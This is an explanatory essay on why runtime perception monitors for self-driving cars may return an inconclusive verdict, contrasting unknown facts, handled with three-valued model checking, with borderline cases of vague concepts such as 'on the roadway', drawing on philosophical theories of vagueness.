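# Unknown and borderline: two reasons why a perception monitor may reach no verdict

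## What does a perception monitor report when it answers neither yes nor no?

A perception monitor is a program that uses information about the surroundings from sensors and trained models to check a running system, such as a self-driving car or a robot arm, against a formal requirement. Its verdict is satisfied, violated or inconclusive, and engineers commonly write the last as "?".

A monitor may output "?" for two different reasons. The statement is unknown when it is true or false but the available information does not settle which. The case is borderline when the sensors have delivered every relevant fact, but a concept in the requirement neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.

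### Requirements, traces and verdicts

Runtime verification is the study of monitors, which check one execution of a system, live or from a recording. Model checking is more exhaustive because it covers every execution that a model of the system permits, but it requires such a model. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011) note in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* that runtime verification also works on black boxes, systems for which no model is available. A car that steers by neural networks is close to being a black box in this sense.

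Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues (2018), in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, divide the work into three steps: specify the behaviour, produce a monitor from the specification, and connect the monitor to the running system. Take this requirement for a car: "whenever a pedestrian is on the roadway ahead, the car brakes within one second". It contains two atomic propositions, basic statements that the requirement does not break down further. Let p stand for "a pedestrian is on the roadway ahead" and b for "the car is braking". Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, supplies the connecting words, and the requirement becomes

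always (p → b within 1 s).

At every moment, if p holds, then b must hold at that moment or at some moment in the second that follows.

A trace is the sequence of observations that the monitor reads, one entry per time step. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, writes each entry as the set of atomic propositions that are true at that step. At ten steps per second, a stretch of driving might look like this:

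∅, ∅, {p}, {p}, {p}, {p, b}, {p, b}, …

The pedestrian enters the roadway at step 3 and the car brakes at step 6, three tenths of a second later, which is soon enough. If the car had not braked by step 13, it would have violated the requirement. The requirement defines a set of admissible traces, and the monitor checks whether the observed trace is in that set.

Writing the requirement in logic removes some of the ambiguity of English. "Within one second" could mean a second from the pedestrian's first step off the pavement or from any later moment, and the formula specifies which. But the logic treats p as a single symbol, so anything unclear in "on the roadway" remains unclear. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish a specification, which is a text, from the property it describes, which is a set of traces. They warn that a specification in an ambiguous language such as English may leave it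 unclear which property its writer meant.

Bauer and colleagues argue that having only two verdicts is misleading, because a monitor reads a trace that has not ended. Their example is the requirement that nothing bad happens before a program calls its initialisation routine. The program permanently violates this requirement if the bad event comes first, and permanently satisfies it if the call comes first. Until one of them happens, either answer would be premature, so they add a third verdict, "inconclusive", for a trace that could still go on to satisfy or violate the requirement.

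Bollig gives "?" a wider meaning. The monitor's verdict is true when an observer with the same observations would know that the requirement holds, false when the observer would know that it does not, and "?" otherwise. In one of his examples, a system repeats a routine signal until either an error or a reset occurs, then repeats the routine signal for ever. The requirement is that no error ever occurs. While only routine signals arrive, the verdict is "?". A reset changes it to true, since no error can follow, and an error changes it to false. The observer in this example sees everything that has happened and is uncertain only about what will happen next. But Bollig also allows observers who see only some of the atomic propositions, so the verdict can also be "?" because part of the current state is hidden.

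A car that has braked for every pedestrian so far may fail to brake for the next one, so no finite stretch of driving earns a final "satisfied". Fischer (2025) points out in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* that traditional monitors output "inconclusive" forever for many requirements. To keep the open future from affecting the verdict, it is better to judge one time step at a time, after its one-second window has closed. The verdict for that step is "satisfied" if p was false or the car braked in the window, and "violated" if p was true and the car did not brake. It can remain "?" only if the car did not brake and p has no settled value. In the cases below, the car never brakes within the window.

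### Where the value of p comes from

The value of b comes from the car's own brake signal, but the value of p has to come from a detector, typically a neural network trained on images that people have labelled. *PerceMon* (2021), a tool for monitoring perception systems as they run, reads the detector's output as a sequence of frames, each with a variable number of objects from a fixed set of categories, together with their attributes. The logic in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) also assumes that a tracking algorithm has given each classified object its own identifier across all the frames. According to the paper, relaxing this assumption would require probabilistic reasoning, which is outside its scope.

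Before such a monitor starts work, something has already turned pixels into "person number 4, at this position". *NeuS-QA* (2025), a system that answers questions about long videos using temporal logic, follows the usual convention that an atomic proposition is either true or false. This convention provides no way to express a detector's or a labeller's doubt.

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, argue that to monitor "the gripper is holding the object", engineers have to add a classifier or a handmade feature extractor, which brings its own brittleness and calibration errors, and that a new concept such as "dropping" may require another one. They propose comparing the current camera image directly with reference images, using an encoder that places similar scenes close together in a numerical space.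 In their worked example, the reference images show an object that the gripper has not grasped, and the requirement is that the scene stays like them. Over four frames, the distance to the nearest reference is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the calibrated threshold is 0.409. The monitor gives a positive output for the first three frames and a negative one for the fourth, in which the gripper does have the object. This is correct, but the distance changes gradually while the output switches from yes to no at the threshold, and the monitor has no third output for distances close to it.

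In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) give their monitors a way to withhold an answer. Their atomic statements are thresholds on physical quantities such as distance and speed, but the monitor receives only images. A network estimates from the images how far the system is on the safe side of the threshold. The monitor then subtracts a margin, which the researchers set from the network's past errors so that the result is a valid lower bound at least 90% of the time. The monitor marks the time step SAFE if the lower bound is zero or more, and UNCERTAIN otherwise.

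They tested this on driving recordings from Waymo, the robotaxi company. For one safety-critical requirement, the recorded state of the traffic was safe in 62% of time steps. The better of their two monitors marked 32.6% of steps as SAFE, and about nine in ten of those marks were correct. It marked the other two-thirds as UNCERTAIN, though nearly half of them were safe. Each statement compares a number with a threshold, so it is always either true or false, and UNCERTAIN can only mean that the images did not contain enough information. "A pedestrian is on the roadway" becomes a comparison of that kind only if someone defines it as one.

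Nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) shows that defining one by leg, torso, arm and head relies on four more concepts that are just as hard to specify. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) give a working definition, a person within a road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle. They describe a process in which developers collect situations that exemplify the concept, human labellers interpret the recorded sensor data, and the model learns from their labels. In practice, how much of a person has to be "within a road" depends on how the labellers interpreted the data.

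### Three cases at the kerb

In case A, a delivery van at the side of the street hides a patch of roadway from the car's cameras and radar. A person may or may not be standing there, and a passer-by on the far pavement can see which. The car drives past without braking.

Even here a monitor will output "?" only if its designers have planned for it. The detector's list contains no person behind the van because it contains no information about that patch. Ciucci, Dubois and Lawry (2014), in *Borderline vs. Unknown*, a comparison of logics with three truth-values, describe two ways to treat missing information. Under the closed-world assumption, anything not stated to be true counts as false, so the monitor treats the hidden patch as empty road and outputs "satisfied". Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry does not count as true or false, so p gets no value and the verdict is "?".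 The closed-world assumption is plainly more dangerous for a car passing a van.

In case B, the question is whether a woman is on the roadway. She is standing twenty metres ahead in good daylight, with one foot on the kerb and one on the road. The camera has a clear view of her, and the car has measured her position to the centimetre.

*Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics* (Chouai, Okumus and Kugele, 2026) defines 83 driving relations by explicit rules, including two for pedestrian crossings. Someone is "in" the crossing if the centre point of the body lies inside the crossing's outline, and "intersects" it if any part of the body's footprint, a rectangle on the ground, overlaps it. The same two rules can be applied to the roadway. If the woman's footprint is 60 centimetres wide and its centre lies 5 centimetres on the pavement side of the kerb line, 25 centimetres of it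 are over the road. She is then on the roadway by the footprint rule but not by the centre rule. Both rules are exact and use the same measurements, but the English phrase "on the roadway" fits either.

Czarnecki and Salay call this conceptual uncertainty, one of the seven sources of perceptual uncertainty they list. It arises when people can interpret the definition of a concept differently. The hidden patch in case A is an example of another source on their list, situation or scenario uncertainty, in which distance, occlusion, poor light or clutter limits what anyone could observe from the car. Both can make labellers disagree, and so both can affect the detector through its training data.

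Human reviewers have such doubts even when the data are good. Chouai and colleagues checked their rules against manual labels for relations such as following, overtaking and yielding. The reviewers had a bird's-eye view of each scene, a detailed map and, where needed, the sequence over time. They could label a candidate present, absent or ambiguous, and they chose "ambiguous" for about 47 of 1,607 candidates in one dataset (2.92%) and 31 of 1,266 in the other (2.45%). The researchers left these cases out of the accuracy scores. That is reasonable for scoring a rule, but a car on the road has to handle every scene it meets. The single label "ambiguous" also doesn't show whether a reviewer couldn't tell what had happened, or could tell but was unsure whether to call it yielding.

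In case C, it is dusk and there is rain on the lens. The camera image shows an upright smear near the kerb, probably a person, with no visible feet. The figure may be well back on the pavement, fully on the road, or astride the kerb like the woman in case B. The monitor lacks information, as in case A. But a sharper image might show either an ordinary pedestrian in the middle of the lane or another case like B.

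A monitor with the usual three verdicts may output "?" in all three cases if it makes the open-world assumption and its detector can leave p without a value. A safety engineer who reads the log afterwards then can't tell from the verdicts which case occurred.

### Paul's height and George's marriage

Ciucci and colleagues set the two reasons side by side in a table about four men with familiar first names.

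| Name | Tall | Single |
|---|---|---|
| John | true | true |
| Paul | borderline | true |
| George | false | unknown |
| Ringo | false | false |

Paul's entry under "tall" is a matter of height. In one passage the three authors treat men from 1.80 m upwards as clearly tall and those between 1.70 m and 1.80 m as borderline; in another the borderline band starts at 1.6 m, and they concede that limits of this kind are too precise to be faithful to the word. The exact band matters little. Paul can stand against a wall while somebody reads 1.75 m off the tape, and "tall" will still neither clearly apply to him nor clearly fail to. (Philosophers disagree about why, and some hold that there is a sharp boundary whose place we cannot know.)

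The word "single" is not vague, at least as the table uses it. George is either married or not, and whoever filled in his entry did not know which. Case A is like George's and case B is like Paul's. The counterpart of case C would be a man whose height a witness puts somewhere between 1.65 m and 1.85 m.

Computers often store a table like this with 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for everything else, so Paul and George have the same entry in their respective columns. Ciucci and colleagues argue that the two entries differ in kind. Paul's ½ is one of three possible answers, so his description is complete, whereas George's ½ means that the answer, which can only be true or false, is missing.

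Anyone who builds a monitor or acts on its verdicts faces several questions. How can a verdict be unknown when the fact itself is settled, and what makes a case borderline when nothing is hidden? Is a borderline case another hidden fact, one that no sensor can detect? Can a logic with a third value distinguish unknown from borderline, and do the monitors that engineers already use do so? If not, what would a monitor have to output to distinguish them? What can further sensing, waiting, training data or a sharper definition each resolve? Can a trained classifier distinguish an ambiguous scene from one that is merely unlike its training images?

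## How can a verdict be unknown when the fact is settled?

In case A, the passer-by can see whether anybody is behind the van but the car's sensors cannot, so the monitor needs a way to compute a verdict without that information.

Computer scientists developed a three-valued logic for a different purpose. Many systems have more states than a model checker can visit, so engineers often explore only some of them. In 1999 Bruns and Godefroid, in *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics*, asked what a partial search establishes about the whole system. They proposed marking the missing information in the model and giving formulas a third value, "unknown whether true or false". One application they suggest is a system with variables that an observer cannot read at certain moments. A car driving past a van is such a system.

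### A model with gaps

A Kripke structure, the usual model in model checking, consists of states, transitions between states, and a label (true or false) for every atomic proposition in every state. In a partial Kripke structure, a label may also be "unknown". Every state needs at least one outgoing transition, so engineers model a run that has ended by giving its last state a transition to itself.

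Three states are enough to model Case A if each step lasts one second. "Within one second" then means "in this state or the next one".

| State | Situation | p (pedestrian on the roadway ahead) | b (car is braking) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | The whole roadway ahead is in view | false | false | s1 |
| s1 | The van hides a patch of it | unknown | false | s2 |
| s2 | The van is behind the car | false | false | s2 |

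"If p, then b" has the same meaning in this logic as "not p, or b". The braking rule therefore becomes

always (not p, or b, or next b),

where "next b" means that the car is braking in the following state.

A completion fills in every unknown label with true or false. The model above has two completions, one with a pedestrian behind the van and one without. Models with loops can have many more, because a state that leads back to itself may receive a different label on each pass.

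Unknown labels can also arise when one state of the model stands for many states of the real system. Godefroid's survey *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification* gives the rule for this case. The label is true if the proposition holds in all the real states in the group, false if it holds in none, and unknown if it holds in only some. A camera image groups streets in much the same way. The picture of the van is identical whether or not somebody is standing behind it, so the group includes both kinds of street and p is labelled unknown.

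### Calculating with unknown labels

Bruns and Godefroid combine the labels using strong Kleene logic, which ranks the three values from lowest to highest as false, unknown, true. "And" takes the lower of two values and "or" takes the higher. "Not" swaps true with false and leaves unknown as it is.

| x | y | x and y | x or y |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
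| true | false | false | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | false | unknown |
| false | false | false | false |

One false part makes an "and" false, and one true part makes an "or" true, whatever the other part turns out to be. "Always" works like a long "and" over all the states.

In s0 and s2, p is false, so "not p" is true and the rule holds. In s1, "not p" is unknown, b is false, and b is false in the next state. The highest of these three values is "unknown". "Always" then takes the lowest value over the three states, which is also "unknown", so the monitor outputs "?".

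Now suppose the car starts to brake in s2. "Next b" is then true in s1, which makes the whole "or" true, so the verdict is "satisfied", although it remains unknown whether anyone was behind the van. Or suppose a pedestrian is in plain view in s0 and the car doesn't brake in either of the first two seconds. The rule is then false in s0, which makes "always" false whatever is in the hidden patch. A third value is useful because it allows a monitor to reach a definite verdict from incomplete information whenever the missing part cannot change it.

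Bruns and Godefroid also rank the values by how much information they carry, with unknown below both true and false, neither of which ranks above the other. One structure is at least as complete as another if their states can be matched so that labels only gain information from the second to the first, and every transition in either structure has a counterpart in the other. Bruns and Godefroid prove that a formula that is true or false on a partial structure keeps that value on every more complete one. So once a monitor has output "satisfied", filling in missing information will not change that verdict.

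The theorem assumes that the labels already marked true or false are correct. If a detector labels the hidden patch "no pedestrian" when a pedestrian is there, the real street is not a completion of the model, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Two ordinary checks instead of one new one

Engineers do not need new software for this. Bruns and Godefroid showed in *Generalized Model Checking* (2000) that two runs of a standard two-valued model checker are enough to compute the same answer.

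The procedure first gives every atomic proposition an opposite. For p this is p̄, "no pedestrian is on the roadway ahead", which is true where p is false, false where p is true, and unknown where p is unknown. The formula is then rewritten without any "not", so the braking rule becomes "always (p̄, or b, or next b)". The model checker runs twice, treating every unknown label as false in the pessimistic run and as true in the optimistic run. The formula's value is true if it passes the pessimistic run, false if it fails the optimistic run, and unknown otherwise.

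For case A, the pessimistic run sets p̄ to false in s1. The car isn't braking, so the rule fails. The optimistic run sets p̄ to true, and the rule passes. The two runs disagree, so the result is unknown, which matches the calculation by hand.

Leaving out the opposites would be dangerous. If an engineer simply replaced the unknown p with false, as under the closed-world assumption from the previous section, the road in s1 would be treated as empty, and the car would pass a check that was meant to be pessimistic.

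With p̄ as the opposite of p, the pessimistic run treats both as false in s1, and the optimistic run treats both as true. On a real street, exactly one of them is true, because there either is a pedestrian or there isn't. The two runs therefore give lower and upper limits on the answer that are sometimes further apart than the real possibilities.

### When the method of evaluation causes the "?"

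Suppose an engineer writes the rule for passing a van like this: "the patch behind the van is empty, or it is not empty and the car is braking". With a for "the patch is empty" and b for "the car is braking", the formula is

a, or (not a and b).

The car brakes and cannot see the patch, so b is true and a is unknown. The first row below shows the Kleene calculation, and the other two show the completions.

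| a | b | not a | not a and b | a, or (not a and b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | true | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| true | true | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | true | true |

The rule holds whether the patch is empty or occupied, yet the monitor outputs "?". Strong Kleene logic computes the value of a compound statement only from the values of its parts. At the "or", it combines two unknowns without using the fact that both depend on the same patch of road.

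In two-valued logic, "a, or (not a and b)" is equivalent to the shorter "a or b". The Kleene tables give true for the shorter formula, because b is true. So two engineers could write equivalent requirements, apply them to the same drive, and get "?" from one monitor and "satisfied" from the other.

Bruns and Godefroid make the same point with "q and (p or not p)", where q is true and p is unknown. The part in brackets is the law of excluded middle, but it also comes out as unknown. They therefore define a more exact semantics, called thorough semantics, in which a formula is true on a partial model if every completion satisfies it, false if none do, and unknown if only some do. Supervaluation, a rule that philosophers apply to vague words, has the same form.

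Generalised model checking is the problem of deciding whether a partial model has any completion that satisfies a given formula. Finding the thorough value means checking whether some completion satisfies the formula and whether some completion violates it. If no label is unknown, there is only one system to check, and the problem is ordinary model checking. If every label is unknown, the problem is satisfiability, which means deciding whether any system at all could satisfy the formula.

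Evaluating a rule part by part with the Kleene tables can also miss violations. Take the rule "if a pedestrian is on the patch, the car brakes, and if not, the car holds its speed", and suppose the car accelerates past the van. If somebody was there, the car broke the first half of the rule, and if nobody was there, it broke the second. The Kleene tables give the value unknown to both halves and to the whole rule. If an engineer gave each half its own monitor, both would correctly return "?", and neither would reveal that the car had broken the combined rule.

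*LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited* (Godefroid and Piterman, 2009) describes a computer program with the same problem. The program sets one variable to twice the output of an unknown function, so that variable is even, and sets another to an output of the same function, which may be odd or even. The formula in effect requires the second variable to be odd and even at the same moment. The Kleene-based check returns unknown, but the exact check returns false whatever the function does. The paper notes that the software checkers SLAM and BLAST could not establish this. If they had the function's code, they would examine it and refine their model step by step, but each refinement may double the model's size, and the process may never end. A car would similarly waste effort if it slowed down to look behind the van for a fact that could not change the verdict.

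The exact semantics is still limited by the model it is applied to. Suppose a camera sees a man walk behind two parked vans, and the camera covers every way out. "Somebody is behind the first van" and "somebody is behind the second van" are both unknown, but it is certain that one of them is true. A partial Kripke structure labels each proposition separately, so its completions include one in which both are false. "Somebody is behind the first van or the second" is therefore unknown even under the exact semantics. The engineer can avoid this by adding that statement as a separate atomic proposition and labelling it true.

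### The price of an exact answer

The Kleene-based check takes about as much computation as ordinary model checking, since it consists of two ordinary runs. The exact check can take far more. Godefroid lists how the time or memory required grows with the length of the formula.

| Logic | Kleene-based check | Exact check |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic ("and", "or", "not") | linear | NP-complete |
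| CTL, a temporal logic for branching futures | linear | EXPTIME-complete |
| LTL, a temporal logic for single sequences of events | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

For propositional logic, the obvious method is to try every way of filling in the unknowns as true or false. Twenty unknown statements have more than a million combinations, and nobody has found a method for NP-complete problems that avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. EXPTIME-complete problems provably take exponential time in the worst case. For LTL the growth is doubly exponential, which means the exponent itself grows exponentially. Bruns and Godefroid placed LTL in the EXPTIME class in 2000, but Godefroid and Piterman found an error in the proof nine years later.

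Part of the difficulty with LTL comes from branching. Suppose p is unknown in a state with two possible next states, one where p is true and one where p is false. The formula "p has the same value now and at the next step" can be satisfied on either path by choosing the right value for p in the starting state, but no single value works for both. An algorithm has to find values that work for all possible futures at once. A monitor that reads one recorded drive has only one path, so this difficulty does not arise.

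The size of the model matters less. According to Godefroid and Piterman, the time for the exact check on an LTL formula grows only linearly with the size of the model if the formula is a safety property, meaning that a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to show any violation. The braking rule is a safety property, since one second without braking is enough to show a violation. For rules with no deadline, such as "every request eventually gets a response", the growth is quadratic. Formulas are usually short and models large, so the worst cases in the table are less serious than they look.

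Often the exact check is unnecessary. *Model Checking Vs. Generalized Model Checking* (Godefroid and Huth, 2005) calls a formula self-minimising if the method that needs less computation already gives the exact answer, and it provides a simple test that guarantees this. The test moves every "not" inwards until it stands directly in front of an atomic proposition. If no proposition then occurs both with and without a "not", the formula is self-minimising.

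The braking rule passes the test because p occurs only with "not" and b only without it. So when the monitor outputs "?" for case A, the cause is the hidden patch, not the method of evaluation. The formula "a, or (not a and b)" fails the test because a occurs both with and without "not", and the rule about braking or holding speed fails because p does. Some formulas fail the test but still don't need the exact check. One is "the car brakes if a pedestrian is there, and a pedestrian is there if the car brakes". Godefroid and Huth show that formulas of this form are self-minimising, although both propositions occur with and without "not".

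A formula that needs the exact check can sometimes be replaced by an equivalent one for which the faster method is exact. For example, "a or b" can replace "a, or (not a and b)". Every propositional formula has such an equivalent, but it may be much longer, and finding it is as hard as running the exact check. LTL and CTL formulas do not always have one within the same logic.

In *How Thorough is Thorough Enough?* (2005), Gurfinkel and Chechik observe that an inconclusive result can lead engineers to refine a model needlessly, and they identify practical cases in which the exact check is unnecessary or can run efficiently. Nejati, Gheorghiu and Chechik turned these ideas into a procedure in *Thorough Checking Revisited*. It runs the faster check first and stops if the answer is true or false. If the answer is unknown, it tests whether the formula is self-minimising and, if so, accepts that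 answer. Otherwise it rewrites the formula and runs the faster check again. *Thorough Checking Revisited* also notes that the test for propositions that occur both positively and negatively works for partial Kripke structures but not for every kind of partial model.

A team designing a perception monitor could do most of this before driving the car. The test takes one pass over the formula and needs no driving data, and it identifies which requirements can produce a "?" that is unrelated to the sensors.

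### What an unknown label takes for granted

All these results depend on the assumption that every unknown label stands for a definite true or a definite false. This assumption is part of the definition of a completion, which must be an ordinary Kripke structure with only those two labels. It also justifies the exact semantics. The verdict on "a, or (not a and b)" should be "satisfied" because the patch is either empty or not, and the rule holds in both cases.

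Under this assumption, filling in a label reveals a fact that was already settled. If the passer-by reports that nobody was behind the van, the car had complied with the rule all along. If the passer-by reports that a child was there, the car had already broken the rule when the monitor output "?".

An engineer could also store p as unknown in case B, where the woman is astride the kerb. The Kleene tables would work as before, and the model would again have two completions, one with a pedestrian on the roadway and one without. But the car has already measured her position to the centimetre, and the passer-by can see nothing that would show which completion is right.

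## What makes a fully observed case borderline?

Even if the car in case B measured the angle of the woman's feet and the share of her weight on each, it would be no closer to settling whether "a pedestrian is on the roadway" is true. Semantic indeterminacy is the view that in such cases the meaning of the words leaves the truth-value open. English speakers agree that someone in the middle of the lane is on the roadway and that someone by the shop fronts is not. On this view, their use of the phrase doesn't settle whether it applies to a person halfway between.

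The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave an early version of the idea in a 1902 dictionary entry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* quotes his claim that the uncertainty comes from indeterminate habits of language, not from anyone's ignorance. *Vagueness* also separates relative from absolute borderline cases. A boy may be a relative borderline case of "obese" because his mother can't tell by looking at him, though she could settle the question by calculating his body mass index. Relative borderline cases are unknowns in this report's terms. A case is absolutely borderline only if no possible inquiry would settle it.

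Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, uses an invented word to show how a case can be borderline even when it is fully known. A number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, and the definition contains nothing else. A mathematician can know everything about 14 and still be unable to say whether it is nice, because the definition does not cover it. Fine calls vagueness a deficiency of meaning. Deciding whether 13, 14 and 15 are nice would remove the deficiency by extending the meaning of "nice", without changing any case the definition already covers.

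### Ambiguity, generality and measurement error

Fine contrasts this with a word that has two complete definitions. On one, a number is nice if and only if it is greater than 15, and on the other, if and only if it is greater than 14. The number 15 then gets two answers instead of none, which is ambiguity. "On the pavement" is also ambiguous, because "pavement" means the footpath in British English and the hard surface of the road in American engineering. If a camera shows a man in the middle of the lane, "he is on the pavement" is false in the British sense and true in the American one.

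The engineer who wrote the requirement can clear up this ambiguity by saying which sense she meant, but she can't settle the case of the woman at the kerb that way. "On the roadway" has no established sense that includes people whose footprint overlaps the road by 25 centimetres but excludes those whose footprint overlaps it by 24, so the engineer can't have meant that when she wrote the requirement. If she now picks a cutoff, she is making a stipulation, a decision about where a vague phrase applies for the purposes of a requirement.

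A word can also lack detail without being vague in that respect. A detector that reports "person" when a child is in plain view omits the child's age, but "person" clearly applies. Philosophers call this generality. Fine's example is "greater than 15", which is true of infinitely many numbers but has no borderline cases.

Measurement error makes a case unknown rather than borderline. Suppose the engineers have stipulated that a pedestrian is on the roadway when the centre of the body is past the kerb line. If a man's centre is three millimetres from that line and the car measures to the nearest centimetre, whether he is on the roadway is unknown, but a better instrument would settle it. A better instrument would not settle case B, because nobody has yet stipulated a rule that covers the woman in it.

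### Borderline as a third status

One approach gives case B a status of its own. Ciucci and colleagues attribute this approach to the computer scientists Lawry and González Rodríguez, who treat a situation as completely described when each statement is assigned one of three values: clearly true, borderline or clearly false. Two yes-or-no questions are enough to record a statement's value: is it clearly true, and is it at least borderline true? For a person in the middle of the lane, both answers are yes, and for a person by the shops, both are no. For the woman at the kerb, the first answer is no and the second is yes.

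Lawry and González Rodríguez use the strong Kleene tables to combine these values. In case B, "not p" is borderline and the car does not brake, so the braking rule is borderline too. The car neither clearly kept the rule nor clearly broke it, and on this account that description is complete.

The tables also make "she is on the roadway or she is not" borderline. The same result was clearly a flaw for the patch behind the van, which is either occupied or empty, but it is less obviously wrong for a borderline case. The philosopher Michael Tye accepts it in his use of Kleene's logic, which Dinis (2017) reviews in *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox*. Tye notes that such a sentence can never be false and calls it a quasi-tautology. Rosanna Keefe, whom Dinis quotes, objects that people assert sentences because they are true, and that never being false is not enough.

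Fine's objection to the tables is harder to answer. He imagines a blob that is on the border between pink and red and is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and small" is then indefinite, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing counts as both. Both sentences join two borderline statements with "and", and a truth-table uses only the truth-values of those statements, so it has to give both sentences the same value. Fine uses the term "penumbral connection" for a logical relation between borderline statements, such as the one that prevents the blob from being both pink and red. He argues that adding more truth-values does not help as long as joining two indefinite statements with "and" has to produce an indefinite one.

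His premise is open to some doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments suggest that people are about as willing to say that a borderline case is both one thing and the other as to say that it is neither. Anyone looking at the woman might well say that she is on the road and she isn't. But the objection can be made without a contradiction or a colour, using the example of a second pedestrian.

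### Three places to draw the line

Fine's own account, supervaluationism, starts from the ways speakers could make a vague word sharp. An admissible way of doing so, called a precisification, has to agree with every clear case and respect the penumbral connections. A sentence is true if it is true on every complete precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. A case is borderline when the word applies to it on some complete precisifications and not on others.

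Suppose "on the roadway" has only three admissible lines, and the centre of the body has to be past the line. One line runs 30 centimetres on the pavement side of the kerb, one along the kerb, and one 30 centimetres out in the road. For a footprint 60 centimetres wide, these correspond to requiring some, half or all of it to be over the road. The woman's centre is 5 centimetres on the pavement side. A man of the same width stands beside her, with his centre 10 centimetres on the road side.

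| Statement | Line 30 cm back | Line at the kerb | Line 30 cm out | Fine's rule | Kleene tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman is on the roadway | true | false | false | neither | borderline |
| The man is on the roadway | true | true | false | neither | borderline |
| The woman is on the roadway or she is not | true | true | true | true | borderline |
| The man is on the roadway and the woman is not | false | true | false | neither | borderline |
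| The woman is on the roadway and the man is not | false | false | false | false | borderline |

The last statement should be false, because the man is further out than the woman and no sensible line could include her and exclude him. The Kleene tables cannot account for this. Ciucci and colleagues make the same point with a row of men in order of height, where anyone who counts one man as tall must also count every taller man as tall.

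In case B, where the woman is alone, the braking rule is neither true nor false. The car broke the rule if the line is 30 centimetres back, but kept it on the other two lines, which put her off the roadway and leave nobody to brake for. Fine's rule requires the same result on all three lines, so two out of three in the car's favour is not enough. A similar calculation fills in the hidden patch behind the van, but there one completion describes the real street, whereas the meaning of "roadway" in English doesn't make any of the three lines the correct one.

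A drawback of this account is that an "or" statement can be true when neither half is. Fine defends this by comparison with an ambiguous sentence. Suppose John has gone to the river bank to fish, and someone says "John went to the bank or he didn't". The sentence is true whether "bank" means a river's edge or a financial institution, although "John went to the bank" is true in only one of these senses. Tye replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an ambiguous sentence has no truth-value until somebody disambiguates it. An engineer might likewise say that her requirement has no truth-value until she chooses a line.

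The difficulty is sharper when the woman moves. Suppose she shuffles from the shop fronts into the lane one centimetre at a time. On every precisification she comes onto the roadway at some centimetre, so Fine's rule makes it true that there is such a centimetre, although it is not true of any particular one. To critics this sounds like a sharp boundary. Fine answers that the sentence is true because of a different centimetre on each precisification, and that its truth no more makes "on the roadway" precise than the truth of "she is on the roadway or she is not" makes the woman a clear case.

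He also argues for his rule from three demands. A sentence must behave classically once every word is precise, keep any definite truth-value as words become more precise, and, if it is indefinite, be able to become either true or false. If every partial sharpening can be completed, only his rule meets all three. That is a good reason to prefer it to the Kleene tables for requirements with several vague parts, where the connections between the parts matter. For a single atomic proposition such as p, the two accounts agree that case B is borderline.

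Fine has since given up the idea that a single case can be borderline by itself. On his 2020 view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a case is borderline only relative to a range of cases, just as an object is heavy only relative to a gravitational field. Anyone who judges every position between the shop fronts and the lane has to suspend judgement somewhere, but no particular position requires it. Timothy Williamson objects that the logic Fine needs for this rejects too many harmless inferences. If Fine is right, "borderline" in the log for case B would describe the woman's place in a series of positions, and could not be a property of one camera frame.

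### Competent speakers who go either way

Shapiro (2006), in *Vagueness in Context*, starts from what people say when they meet a borderline case, which Kleene's tables and Fine's rule have little to do with. A man can be tall for an accountant and short for a basketball player. Shapiro holds that even after speakers have fixed the comparison group, a competent speaker can sometimes judge a borderline case either way without misusing the word or getting the facts wrong. He calls this open texture, a term he takes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

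One person labelling the image of the woman at the kerb may write "on the roadway" and another "not on the roadway". On Shapiro's account, neither has made a mistake. Dinis explains that a competent speaker's decision puts a borderline case on one side or the other, and that the decision stays in force until someone withdraws it. The decision also affects similar cases, so a labeller who has just counted the woman as on the roadway cannot, in the same conversation, refuse to count somebody a centimetre further back.

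The philosopher Diana Raffman predicted that people who judge a gradual series of colours switch from "blue" to "green" at some point and then keep to "green" for as long as they can, even when the series runs backwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that she and two psychologists confirmed this in an experiment. A labelling team could check whether the same happens with pedestrians. If it does, labellers who go through a video of someone stepping off a kerb would switch labels at a different frame when they play it in reverse, even though the images and their eyesight are the same.

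The encyclopedia's entry also contains an argument against this much freedom. Someone who writes "judgment" has no reason to take it back on learning that "judgement" is also correct, but someone who has called a ferry seaworthy ought to take the claim back on learning that the ferry is a borderline case. If either answer were simply permissible, like either spelling, there would be nothing to take back. The argument has some force for monitors, since a passenger who learned that "no pedestrian on the roadway" had been one labeller's free choice would want to know more.

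A different complaint concerns the sorites paradox, in which many tiny steps that each seem harmless lead from a clear truth to a clear falsehood, as when the woman shuffles into the lane. Shapiro's solution depends on shifts of context, and Sweeney objects that these shifts have no motivation apart from solving the paradox.

### The edge of the borderline region

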